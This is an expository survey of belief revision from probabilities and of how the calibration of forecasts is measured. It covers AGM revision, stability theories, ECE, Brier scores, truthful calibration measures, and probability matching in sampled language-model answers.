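To revise her beliefs without using probabilities, the forecaster keeps a ranking in which one answer is above another only if it is more than 1.5 times as probable. A is above C, but B is not, since it is only 1.4 times as probable as C. When she learns that the answer isn't A, she crosses A off. Neither remaining answer is above the other, so she believes only "B or C". Conditioning her probabilities gives the same result, because B, now at 0.58, is still 1.4 times as probable as C, at 0.42. The two methods always agree when the evidence only rules out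 answers, because the ranking depends only on ratios and conditioning preserves them. Three answers have only nineteen possible rankings, so a ranking is much less to remember than exact probabilities.

The rule also lets a belief survive when it should. With *t* = 1.3, both A and B rank above C, so a forecaster who learns that it wasn't A believes that it was B, as AGM requires. Whether "A or B" survives therefore depends on whether B was far enough ahead of C on its own.

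The main objection is that you can believe something improbable. With *t* = 1.1, the forecaster believes that A got the job because A is 1.14 times as probable as B, though her credence in A is only 0.40. *Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow, 2023) gives a more extreme example. A deck is 90% likely to be ordinary and 10% likely to consist of 52 aces of spades. If the question is which deck it is and which card you will draw, each possibility with the ordinary deck has a probability of about 1.7%. The trick deck is nearly six times as likely as any of these, so with *t* = 5 you believe you have the trick deck, with a credence of only 10%. This violates the principle that you shouldn't believe what you think is less likely than not.

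Asking only whether the deck is ordinary avoids this, but coarser questions can cause another problem. In a second example, the deck has a 20% chance of being ordinary, and the other 80% is split evenly among 52 trick decks, each consisting of one card repeated. If you ask which deck it is, the ordinary one is 13 times as likely as any other, so with *t* = 3 you believe it is ordinary. Then you draw a card, say the seven of hearts. The deck of sevens of hearts is now four times as likely as the ordinary one, so you believe you have that deck instead. Any other card would have had the same effect, so you could have known before drawing that you would change your mind. Asking about the deck and the card together prevents the reversal here, but that kind of detailed question led to the improbable belief in the first example.

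### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb's theory is designed to keep believed claims probable. A claim is *stable* at one half if its probability stays above one half given any evidence compatible with it. Delgrande and colleagues give a simple test for stability, which requires each possibility the claim allows to be more probable than all the possibilities it excludes put together.

"A or B" passes the test because A (0.40) and B (0.35) are each more probable than C (0.25). In the test's worst case, the forecaster learns that A didn't get the job, and the probability of "A or B" falls to 0.58. Neither A nor B is stable alone, so "A or B" is the strongest stable claim. On the strict version of Leitgeb's theory, the forecaster therefore believes "A or B" and whatever follows from it.

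Stable claims always form a nested series from strongest to weakest, which gives a ranking suitable for AGM revision. Here A and B rank equally at the top, with C below them. If the forecaster learns that it wasn't A, the case in which the 0.70 threshold failed, the ranking gives B. Conditioning also gives B, which now has a probability of 0.58 and is stable.

Now suppose she learns instead that it wasn't C, which she already believed. AGM revision changes nothing, and she still believes only "A or B". But conditioning raises the probability of A to 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53. A is now more probable than B and therefore stable, so she should believe that A got the job. The methods disagree, as Lin and Kelly's theorem implies they sometimes must. This time conditioning violates Inclusion, because she gains a belief that doesn't follow from her old beliefs and what she just learned.

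Leitgeb prefers to relax the theory so that one's strongest belief must be stable but needn't be the strongest stable claim available. The forecaster may then keep believing only "A or B" after learning that it wasn't C, because that claim is stable too, but she must raise her threshold for belief from 0.75, her old credence in "A or B", to 1. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, finds it hard to see why this change would be rational unless one already accepts the AGM postulates. The relaxed theory also no longer determines what she should believe, even given her credences and the standard of stability.

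Mierzewski (2018) showed in *Probabilistic Stability* that a stricter standard of stability doesn't restore agreement in general either. But AGM and conditioning are more closely connected than these failures suggest. Suppose the forecaster forgets her credences and remembers only the ranking. She could use the principle of maximum entropy to reconstruct credences that fit the ranking while assuming as little else as possible. A and B would then be equally probable, so on learning that it wasn't C she would have no reason to prefer A. Mierzewski proved that conditioning credences reconstructed this way always gives AGM revision, so AGM can be seen as what a careful reasoner does after losing the exact probabilities.

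Leitgeb's theory can also rule out beliefs that seem safe. Genin describes a doctor who thinks there is a 1/2 chance that a patient will survive exactly one month, a 1/4 chance of exactly two months, a 1/8 chance of three, and so on. She is more than 99.9% sure that he will die within the year. But if she learned that he would survive more than eleven months, that credence would fall to 1/2, so "within the year" isn't stable. The same is true of any other limit, and the theory therefore doesn't allow her to believe anything about how long he will live. The odds rule, with a suitable value of *t*, lets her believe that he will live at most ten months.

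### Ways to keep both tracking and high probability

Lin and Kelly's rule achieves tracking but allows beliefs with a credence below one half. Leitgeb's theory keeps beliefs above one half, but revision by its ranking doesn't track. Both theories fall short while they rank only the separate answers. One solution is to rank every claim that can be built from the answers, such as "A or B". Both theories can then be reformulated to meet both demands, but the ranking is much larger. Three answers give eight claims, counting the contradiction and the certain truth.

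Mierzewski (2025) instead defines the revised belief as the strongest stable claim after conditioning. By definition, beliefs then stay in step with the probabilities, and every belief keeps a probability above one half. This kind of revision is hard to describe without mentioning probabilities, but Mierzewski gives a complete set of conditions that does so. No ranking of the possibilities is enough to describe it. The conditions involve complicated comparisons between combinations of possibilities, and Mierzewski acknowledges that these may implicitly carry probabilistic information.

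This kind of revision satisfies Preservation but not Inclusion. It can also leave you without a belief that you would hold whichever way a question was answered. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from an urn with four red, three green and three blue balls. If you learned that the ball was green, you would believe that it wasn't blue. If you learned that it wasn't green, red would have a probability of 4/7, so you would again believe that it wasn't blue. Yet before learning either, you may not believe this, because no claim stronger than "red, green or blue" is stable. Mierzewski suggests that this may be an unavoidable consequence of Preservation, and leaves readers to judge how irrational it is.

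Delgrande and colleagues start from AGM and ask how the credences should change to fit it. They also drop the assumption that one becomes certain of what one learns. Under Jeffrey's rule, evidence may move the probability of a claim to any new value. The possibilities in which the claim is true keep their probabilities relative to one another, as do those in which it is false. Suppose the forecaster hears a rumour that A didn't get the job and lowers A's probability from 0.40 to 0.10. B and C then share the remaining 0.90 in their old ratio, which gives B 0.525 and C 0.375. B is stable at one half, so she believes that B got the job, and therefore that A didn't, though she is only 90% sure that A didn't. The original AGM postulates determine what to believe after a piece of evidence but not how to rank the possibilities for the next one. The revised probabilities provide that ranking, so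 the forecaster can revise again.

### Beliefs that depend on the question

Goodman and Salow accept that ordinary, reasonable beliefs break both Inclusion and Preservation. On their account, what someone believes depends on the question she is considering. She takes the possible answers from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and believes that the truth is among them. If the last answer she needs is tied with others, she includes those too.

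Goodman and Salow illustrate this with a fair coin tossed until it lands heads. With a threshold of 99%, you believe that heads will come within seven tosses, which has a probability of 99.2%. If the first toss lands tails, you now believe that heads will come within the next seven. You no longer believe that it will come by the seventh toss overall, even though one tail was compatible with that belief. Suppose instead that you leave before the first toss and later learn that heads did come within seven. The chance that it came within six is then also 99.2%, so you now believe that it did. You have gained a new belief by learning something you already believed. They think this is right because evidence is a better basis for further conclusions than an uncertain belief is.

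Their account does satisfy one AGM principle, that learning something you already believe never makes you give up a belief. Simply believing whatever has a probability above some threshold doesn't guarantee even this.

In the table below, every method starts with the credences 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the belief "A or B".

| Method | Belief after learning "not A" | Belief after learning "not C" |
|---|---|---|
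| AGM revision of "A or B" | B | A or B |
| Conditioning, then a threshold of 0.70 | B or C | A or B |
| Conditioning, then Lin and Kelly's rule with *t* = 1.5 | B or C | A or B |
| Conditioning, then the strongest claim stable at one half | B | A |
| Conditioning, then Goodman and Salow's rule at 0.70 | B or C | A or B |

What someone believes about a problem can depend on how she frames the question. Suppose you toss a fair coin 100 times. If the question is how many heads there will be, you can believe that there won't be more than 90, but if the question is what the exact sequence will be, you can't rule out any answer because all of them are equally probable.

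Framing also affects how you respond to evidence. Suppose the deck is 90% likely to be ordinary and the threshold for belief is 85%. If the question is only whether the deck is ordinary, you believe that it is. Drawing an ace of spades then raises the chance of the trick deck from 10% to about 85.5%, so you reverse your belief, even though an ordinary deck also contains that card. If the question had also covered whether you would draw the ace, you would have started out believing that you wouldn't, and the draw would have contradicted that belief.

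### The same answers before the evidence, different answers after it

So far, one person has had two ways of revising. Tokhadze (2021), in *Hybrid Impermissivism and the Diachronic Coordination Problem*, compares two people who revise in the same way. Cathy and Julien both believe that God does not exist, but Cathy's credence that God exists is 0.10 and Julien's is 0.02. They then read that the constants of physics are finely tuned for life, and agree that this is 25 times as likely if God exists as if God does not. To update, each multiplies the odds by 25:

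- Cathy's odds go from 1/9 to 25/9, which is a credence of about 0.73.
- Julien's odds go from 1/49 to 25/49, which is a credence of about 0.34.

With a threshold of 0.6, Cathy now believes that God exists. Julien still believes that God does not, with a credence of 0.66.

A different threshold wouldn't remove the problem. If two people's credences differ at all, evidence of some strength will put one above the threshold and leave the other below it. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would take Cathy to about 0.92 but Julien only to 0.67.

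Tokhadze argues against the view that evidence always determines whether to believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, but leaves some freedom over the exact credence. A mostly blue sky, for example, seems to justify believing that it won't rain without fixing a credence to several decimal places. But if the evidence permitted both Cathy's and Julien's credences on Monday, it is hard to see how it could require them to have the same belief on Sunday. A defender of the view might raise the threshold to 0.8, so that both suspend judgment. Tokhadze replies that nothing in Cathy's own beliefs gives her a reason to raise it, since they conflict only with Julien's.

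A weaker view is still possible, that the same evidence may permit belief or suspension of judgment but never both belief and disbelief. Tokhadze proves that two people who follow Leitgeb's theory and update by conditioning will never hold opposite beliefs if they rank the detailed possibilities in the same order. This is because the most probable possibility left open by the evidence is the same for both, and everything either of them believes must be compatible with it. Cathy and Julien don't meet this condition. Even before they read about fine-tuning, Cathy thought "God exists and the constants are finely tuned" was more probable than "God doesn't exist and the constants are finely tuned", and Julien thought the reverse.

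A record of yes-or-no answers therefore doesn't determine what the next answer should be, even if it covers every possible claim. Suppose a second forecaster gives the three applicants credences of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. At a threshold of 0.70, she also believes "A or B" and no stronger claim, so she and the first forecaster give the same answers to every question about the job. When they learn that it wasn't A, her credence in B rises to 0.75 and she says "yes" to B, while the first forecaster, at 0.58, still can't say. For the same reason, someone who sees only that a language model changed its answer after new evidence can't tell whether the change was a mistake.

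Asking the forecasters for their probabilities would reveal the difference before any evidence arrives. So would asking a conditional question such as "If it wasn't A, was it B?", to which the first forecaster would answer "I can't say" and the second "yes".

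## How is the calibration of a series of forecasts measured?

One day's weather can't show whether a 70% chance of rain was the right forecast, but anyone can compare a long series of forecasts with what happened. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *p* she uses, the event occurs in a fraction *p* of the cases to which she gives it. Write *f* for the forecast and let *y* be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The requirement is then

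E[*y* | *f* = *p*] = *p* for every *p* she uses.

Real records almost never meet this exactly, so statisticians need a measure of how far a record falls short. The most common one is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It is the average gap between the forecasts and the frequencies. If *n*(*p*) of the *T* forecasts equal *p*, and the event occurred in a fraction *r*(*p*) of those cases, then

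ECE = Σ (*n*(*p*)/*T*) × |*r*(*p*) − *p*|,

where the sum runs over all the values the forecaster used.

### Two scores for ten forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on five days and a 30% chance on five others, with these results:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.10 |

Each group contains half the forecasts, so the ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.10. Both forecasts were too extreme.

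The *Brier score*, which dates from 1950, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. For a rainy day, the squared difference is 0.01 after a forecast of 90% and 0.49 after a forecast of 30%. For a dry day, it is 0.81 after a forecast of 90% and 0.09 after a forecast of 30%. The sum over the ten days is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09 = 2.10, which gives a Brier score of 0.21.

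This score is the sum of three parts, Brier = calibration − resolution + uncertainty:

- Calibration is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, here 0.10² = 0.01.
- Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's frequency and the overall frequency of 60%. Here it is ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.04. It is high when the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.
- Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It depends only on how often it rained.

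The parts add up to 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. If the forecaster had said 80% instead of 90% and 40% instead of 30%, the calibration part would have been zero and her score would have been 0.20.

### Why calibration is not accuracy

Someone who said 60% on all ten days would have an ECE of zero, since it rained on six of them. But their resolution would also be zero, and their Brier score would be 0.24, worse than the miscalibrated forecaster's 0.21. Dawid likewise observed in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is well calibrated. Foster and Hart (2023) give a starker case, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25.

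The Brier score also penalizes Dev, the forecaster in the first section whose evening forecasts distinguished wetter days from drier ones but whose morning forecasts did not. Both sets are perfectly calibrated, but his evening forecasts of 80% and 60% score 0.20, while his morning forecasts of 70% score slightly worse, at 0.21.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating her actual credence. If her credence is *q* and she states *r*, she expects a penalty of

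*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *r* = *q*. Not every reasonable-looking penalty has this property. Suppose the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring. Someone with a credence of 70% would then expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%, so she should exaggerate. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, charges the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

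Proper scoring rules also penalise incoherence. Cleo, another forecaster from the first section, gave 70% to rain and 50% to a dry day. Her two squared errors add up to 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. If she had said 60% and 40%, the totals would have been 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower Brier penalty in every possible outcome.

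A proper score, such as the Brier score, can't replace a measure of calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, point out that someone who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score above zero. The score is 0.25, however long the series. A poor Brier score may therefore mean that the forecaster is bad or that the events are hard to predict.

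### Where ECE misleads

In small samples, chance alone produces a sizeable ECE. If the chances of rain in the ten-day example had been exactly 90% and 30%, the ECE of ten-day samples would still average about 0.15, so the observed 0.10 is no evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated. Over 1,000 days, split equally between the two forecasts, the average would fall to about 0.014.

More data doesn't help if every forecast has a different value, because each group then contains one case, with a frequency of either 0% or 100%. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states each true probability has an ECE of at least 1/3, and about 0.48 on average, while one who always says 50% has an average ECE of about 0.04 over 100 cases.

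The usual remedy is to put nearby forecasts into one bin and compare their average with how often the forecast events happened. The result depends on the choice of bins. With two equal bins, the ECE of the ten-day record is 0.10. With a single bin it is zero, because the average forecast was 60% and it rained on 60% of the days. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two machine-learning models looked better calibrated. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal.

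ECE can also jump when the forecasts barely change. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, one claim is true and another is false. Forecasting 0.5 for both gives an ECE of zero, since half of the claims with that forecast are true. If the forecast for the true claim rises to 0.5 + ε and the other falls to 0.5 − ε, each claim is in its own group, and the ECE becomes the gap between forecast and outcome, 0.5 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the ECE goes from 0 to 0.49, although both forecasts moved towards the truth and the Brier score improved from 0.25 to 0.24. Using bins of equal width doesn't solve the problem, because an odd number of bins puts both forecasts in the middle bin and gives an error of zero, while an even number separates them at 0.5 and gives an error of 0.49.

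### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose a more direct standard, the *distance from calibration*, which is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the two-claim example with ε = 0.01, moving both forecasts back to 0.5 changes each by 0.01, so the distance is 0.01. Small changes to the forecasts change the distance only slightly. ECE is never smaller than this distance, so a low ECE guarantees that forecasts are close to calibrated, but ECE can also be high when the distance is small.

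The distance is hard to compute, and a record of forecasts and outcomes doesn't fully determine it. A calibrated alternative has to give identical cases the same forecast, and the record doesn't show which cases were identical. Błasiok and colleagues constructed two situations that produce the same record, even though the distance is on the order of 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. They proved that no measure based only on forecasts and outcomes can avoid this quadratic uncertainty.

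The *smooth calibration error*, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008, comes as close as such a measure can. One chooses a weight *w*(*f*) between −1 and 1 for each forecast value *f* so as to make the average of

*w*(*f*) × (*y* − *f*)

as large as possible. The weights of two forecasts may not differ by more than the forecasts themselves do. Without that restriction, the best weights for the ten-day record would be 1 for the 30% forecasts and −1 for the 90% forecasts, and the result would be 0.10, the same as the ECE. With it, the two weights can differ by at most 0.6, and the result is 0.03. In the two-claim example, the smooth error is about 0.005, compared with an ECE of 0.49.

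Błasiok and colleagues proved that the smooth error is within a factor of two of the smallest distance compatible with the record. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) and *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) also treat it as the best available estimate of the distance. For researchers who want to keep using bins, Błasiok and colleagues suggest adding the bin width to the binned error to get an upper limit on the distance. For the ten-day record, bins 10 points wide give a limit of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A single bin gives 0 + 1 = 1, which is too high to be informative.

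### What a coherent forecaster expects

All these measures are calculated from a finished record. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain in advance that she will be calibrated in the long run, provided she updates by conditioning and learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. According to her own probabilities, each day's error *y* − *f* has an expected value of zero, given everything she knew when she made the forecast. Errors of this kind average out over a long series.

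The theorem also covers any subset of days she can pick out before seeing the weather on them, such as days that follow a rainy day. Calibration on every such subset is a stronger condition than ordinary calibration. Suppose it rains on half of all days but on 80% of days that follow a rainy one. Someone who forecasts from the overall frequency alone will settle on 50% and be calibrated overall, but not on the days after rain.

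Dawid thought the theorem was a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose that over many years it has rained on only 20% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance. She would be incoherent if she lowered her next 30% forecast to 20%, even though that seems sensible. She already knew her record when she arrived at 30%, so changing the number would mean giving one event two probabilities on the same evidence. A coherent forecaster can therefore never conclude that she is miscalibrated, however bad her record, and Dawid doubted that any realistic forecaster would be so sure of herself.

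The guarantee depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) considers forecasters who don't learn the outcomes, and events whose order makes no difference to their probabilities. Such a forecaster expects to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. For example, if a coin has either two heads or two tails, and both are equally likely, someone who never sees the result of a toss should give heads 50% every time, but she knows that the frequency of heads will be either 0% or 100%. If she saw the first result, she would forecast all the others perfectly.

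### Sequences that defeat a forecaster

A forecaster can be certain that its forecasts will be calibrated and still be wrong. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no set of initial credences leads to calibrated forecasts on every possible sequence of outcomes. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) describes a simple way to make any fixed forecasting method miscalibrated. An adversary who can work out each forecast makes it snow on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day, so the ECE is at least 0.5.

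How worrying this is depends on how common such sequences are. Mark Schervish showed that every method fails on uncountably many sequences. Dawid replied that they are still negligible in one sense, since a coherent forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot answered that each method fails on typical sequences, by a standard topological definition of "typical". But a set can be topologically typical and still have a probability of zero, so Belot's result doesn't show that failure is likely. It does show that a coherent forecaster's certainty that her method will succeed comes from her own initial credences, and that someone with different credences need not share it.

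### Calibration against any sequence

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can become as well calibrated as she likes, whatever sequence of weather the adversary chooses. The adversary may know her method and all her past forecasts but must choose each day's weather without seeing that day's random draw. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result could not be true.

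Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, and therefore the chance of rain each day. She can announce that chance rounded to the nearest 10%. For example, she says 70% when the chance is between 65% and 75%. If she says 70% often enough, chance variation will add an error of at most about 5 points, so it will rain on 60% to 80% of those days and her error will be at most 10 points.

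The forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that she doesn't need to. In a finite game where both players may randomise, if one player has a good reply to every strategy of the other, then that player also has a single strategy that does equally well against all of them. The forecaster has a good reply to every adversary, so some randomised method must work against every adversary. Hart's argument shows that *N*³ days are enough for an expected ECE of at most 1/*N*, so 1,000 days are enough for 0.10. The proof doesn't construct the method, although others have done so.

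A forecaster can use such a method without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart remark that this casts doubt on calibration as a test of forecasters. However, forecasters can combine calibration with someone else's expertise. Hart describes a procedure called *calibeating*, which takes another person's forecasts as they arrive and, in the long run, beats their Brier score by the calibration part of that score. In the ten-day example, that part was 0.01, which is how much the forecaster's score would have improved if they had said 80% and 40%.

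Under the smooth calibration error or the distance from calibration, the forecaster doesn't need to randomise. Suppose her forecasts alternate between 49% and 50%, and Belot's adversary makes it snow on every 49% day and on no 50% day. The ECE is about 0.5, but changing the 49% forecasts to 50% would make the record perfectly calibrated, so the distance is only 0.005. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, cite a method by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that uses no randomness and keeps the total distance over *T* forecasts to at most 2√*T* + 1 on every sequence. Over a million forecasts, that is an average of at most about 0.002 per forecast.

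### How fast the error can shrink

Researchers usually state these guarantees for the total error, which is *T* times the ECE. Foster and Vohra's method keeps it to order *T*^(2/3). An adversary who tosses a fair coin forces a total error of order √*T*, because the number of heads differs from *T*/2 by about that much. For two decades, nobody improved on either bound. In 2021, Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to order *T*^0.528. In 2024, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues raised it to *T*^0.54389 in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. They also proved that a forecaster can do better than *T*^(2/3), but didn't calculate by how much.

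Both papers study a simpler game played on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell and the other puts a plus or a minus in it. Before doing so, the second player may erase minuses to the left of that cell and pluses to the right. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few. The cells correspond to forecast values and the signs to uncorrected errors. A plus at 60%, for example, means that it has rained more than 60% of the time after that forecast. On a day when the chance of rain is only 50%, the forecaster can reduce this surplus by saying 60% again, which is why the second player may erase pluses to the right of the chosen cell. Dagan and colleagues showed that good strategies for the second player can be turned into good forecasting methods, and that good strategies for the first player give lower bounds.

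*Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave an efficient method for beating *T*^(2/3), which the earlier proof had not supplied. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. The best possible exponent therefore lies between about 0.544 and 0.663. If the constant factors were all 1, the lowest ECE that a method could guarantee over a million forecasts would be between about 0.002 and 0.0095. The upper figure is only slightly better than the 0.01 from the 1998 bound.

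Qiao and Letian Zheng showed in 2024 that a forecaster can keep the total smooth calibration error to the order of √*T* and that an adversary can force it to at least *T*^(1/3). In November 2026, Ji and Gu proved that the adversary can force it to the order of √*T*, so the two bounds now match. The same holds for distance from calibration. Ji and Gu developed the proof's ideas partly with GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI.

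Fair coin tosses are not enough to force this much smooth error. If it has rained more than the forecasts implied, the forecaster can reduce the surplus by saying slightly more than 50% for a while, which adds little to her smooth error. Ji and Gu's adversary raises the chance of rain above 50% when there is a surplus and lowers it below 50% when there is a shortage. To reduce a surplus, the forecaster must then forecast above the already high chance of rain, and to reduce a shortage, she must forecast below the already low one. Her high forecasts end up too high and her low forecasts too low, and this pattern adds to her smooth error. If she instead lets the surplus or shortage grow to √*T*/3, the adversary repeats the same weather every day from then on, so she can never eliminate it.

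### When misreporting improves the score

A forecaster can improve her calibration by misreporting, for example by saying 60% to offset an earlier error when she knows that the chance of rain is 50%. A calibration measure is *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises her expected error by stating them. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that existing measures are far from truthful.

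In their main example, the days come in blocks of three. Rain on the first day depends on a fair coin, the second day is always dry and the third is always rainy. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, it typically rains on about 46 or 54 of the first days rather than exactly 50, which gives the honest forecaster an ECE of about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, she says 50% again on the second day, which she knows will be dry, and 100% on the third. If it doesn't rain, she says 0% on the second day and 50% on the third, which she knows will be rainy. Every block then has one rainy and one dry day with a forecast of 50%, so her ECE is zero. But her Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

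The same strategy reduces the smooth error and the distance from calibration to zero. Misreporting can also help when the sequence is less artificial. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that whenever outcomes are independent and none is nearly certain, honest forecasts have a total smooth error of order √*T*, while strategic forecasts can keep it to a power of log *T*.

They solve this by calculating the smooth error on a random half of the days and averaging the result over all possible selections. The strategic forecaster can no longer rely on the second rainy or dry day to cancel the first, because the selection may include only one of them. Under this measure, honest forecasting is optimal up to a constant factor, and a forecaster can still keep the total error to the order of √*T* on any sequence. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) applies random selection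 to a measure built for people who act on forecasts.

Exact truthfulness is possible when the forecaster must give all the forecasts before seeing any outcome. Hartline and colleagues first showed how badly existing measures do even then. Replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error under any of the standard measures, whatever the outcomes. Their own measure works like this:

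1. Pick a boundary between 0 and 1 at random and divide the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each of the two bins, subtract the number of events that occurred from the sum of the forecasts, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares, divide by *T*², and average over all possible boundaries.

The expected result is the sum of two parts. The first depends on how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities and is zero for an honest forecaster. The second is the variance of the outcomes, which the forecasts cannot change. A binned error that divides by the number of forecasts in each bin lacks this property, because a forecaster can change those numbers by changing her forecasts.

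For the ten-day record, this measure is 0.003. It would have averaged 0.015 if 90% and 30% had been the true chances of rain, so this result also gives no sign that the forecaster was miscalibrated. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* extends the idea to questions with more than two answers. Unlike the usual calibration errors, its truthful errors ranked the models it compared in the same order regardless of the number of bins.

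Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in large samples can be exactly truthful. Their simplest example applies to measures that ignore the order of the days. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether it rains on each of the first five days, and the next five are sure to be rainy. If the first five are all dry, which has a 1 in 32 chance, an honest forecaster ends up with five dry days at 50% and five rainy days at 100%, which looks miscalibrated. If she keeps saying 50% instead, her record looks perfectly calibrated. She therefore has a lower expected error if she is honest except in this case than if she is always honest.

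The gain from such strategies can be tiny, because they help only after unlikely runs of outcomes. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for chance variation from the smooth calibration error, count negative results as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. An honest forecaster's calibration error seldom exceeds the allowance, so there is seldom anything to gain by departing from the known probabilities, and doing so worsens the Brier score. With this measure, honest forecasting is optimal up to a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of forecasts grows.

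## What does calibration require of yes-or-no answers?

Requiring a forecaster's yes-or-no answers to be calibrated in the same way as probabilities conflicts with requiring her to get as many right as she can. Calibration of this kind would mean that if 70% of some claims are true, she says "yes" to 70% of them.

Suppose someone correctly gives each of 100 claims a probability of 70%. If she says "yes" whenever the probability is above one half, she says "yes" 100 times and is right about 70 times. If she instead says "yes" at random 70% of the time, which psychologists call *probability matching*, her "yes" answers are as frequent as true claims, but she is right less often. A claim is true and answered "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and false and answered "no" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so she is right only 58 times on average. Any other way of choosing 70 claims to answer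 "yes" without further information about them gives the same average, so the randomness doesn't cause the loss of twelve correct answers.

For a probability *p* above one half, matching lowers the share of right answers by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). The loss is greatest, at 12.5 percentage points, when *p* is 75%.

### Why sampled answers can behave this way

Language models first learn to predict the next token under the logarithmic score. Because that score is proper, a model does best when the probability it gives "yes" matches how often "yes" follows. If it gives "yes" 70% and the software draws the answer at a temperature of 1, the model answers "yes" in about 70% of runs, a pattern called probability matching. Two runs on the same claim then agree only 58% of the time, even if the model's token probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Later training can change these probabilities, so a given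 model may behave differently.

The table shows the average results for the 100 claims at different temperatures. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives the more likely answer.

| Temperature | "Yes" answers | of which true | "No" answers | of which the claim was true | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 0 | – | 70 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 59 | 16 | 11 | 64 |
| 1 | 70 | 49 | 30 | 21 | 58 |
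| 2 | 60 | 42 | 40 | 28 | 54 |

A user who can't change the temperature can ask several times and take the majority answer. With eleven runs at a temperature of 1, the majority answer is "yes" for about 92 of the 100 claims and correct for about 67 of the 100.

### What to require instead

A better requirement is that if a forecaster says "yes" at or above a threshold τ, at least a share τ of the claims she says "yes" to should be true. This follows from calibration. Among the claims with forecast *p*, a share *p* are true, and every claim she says "yes" to has a forecast of at least τ. Averaging over those claims gives

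share of "yes" claims that are true = average forecast for those claims ≥ τ.

By the same reasoning, at most a share τ of the claims she says "no" to should be true. Both conditions are needed. Someone who matches probabilities says "yes" at random to 70% of the claims she considers 70% likely. With a threshold of 50%, she meets the first condition because 70% of the "yes" claims are true, but she fails the second because 70% of the "no" claims are true as well.

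If the forecasts are not calibrated, the share of "yes" answers that are correct can fall below the threshold τ by as much as the expected calibration error (ECE) divided by the fraction of claims answered "yes". For example, if the ECE is 0.02, the threshold is 90%, and one claim in ten gets a "yes", the share could be as low as 0.9 − 0.02/0.1 = 70%.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) derives the corresponding bound for "no" answers and tests AI models that return a score instead of text. The models had to decide, for example, whether to block a message or let it through. One model, Jev, had an ECE of 0.034 on one set of harmful and harmless prompts but 0.29 when judging whether scientific documents were relevant. Simple ways of choosing the threshold, such as treating the scores as accurate probabilities, exceeded the permitted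 error rate in about half the settings.

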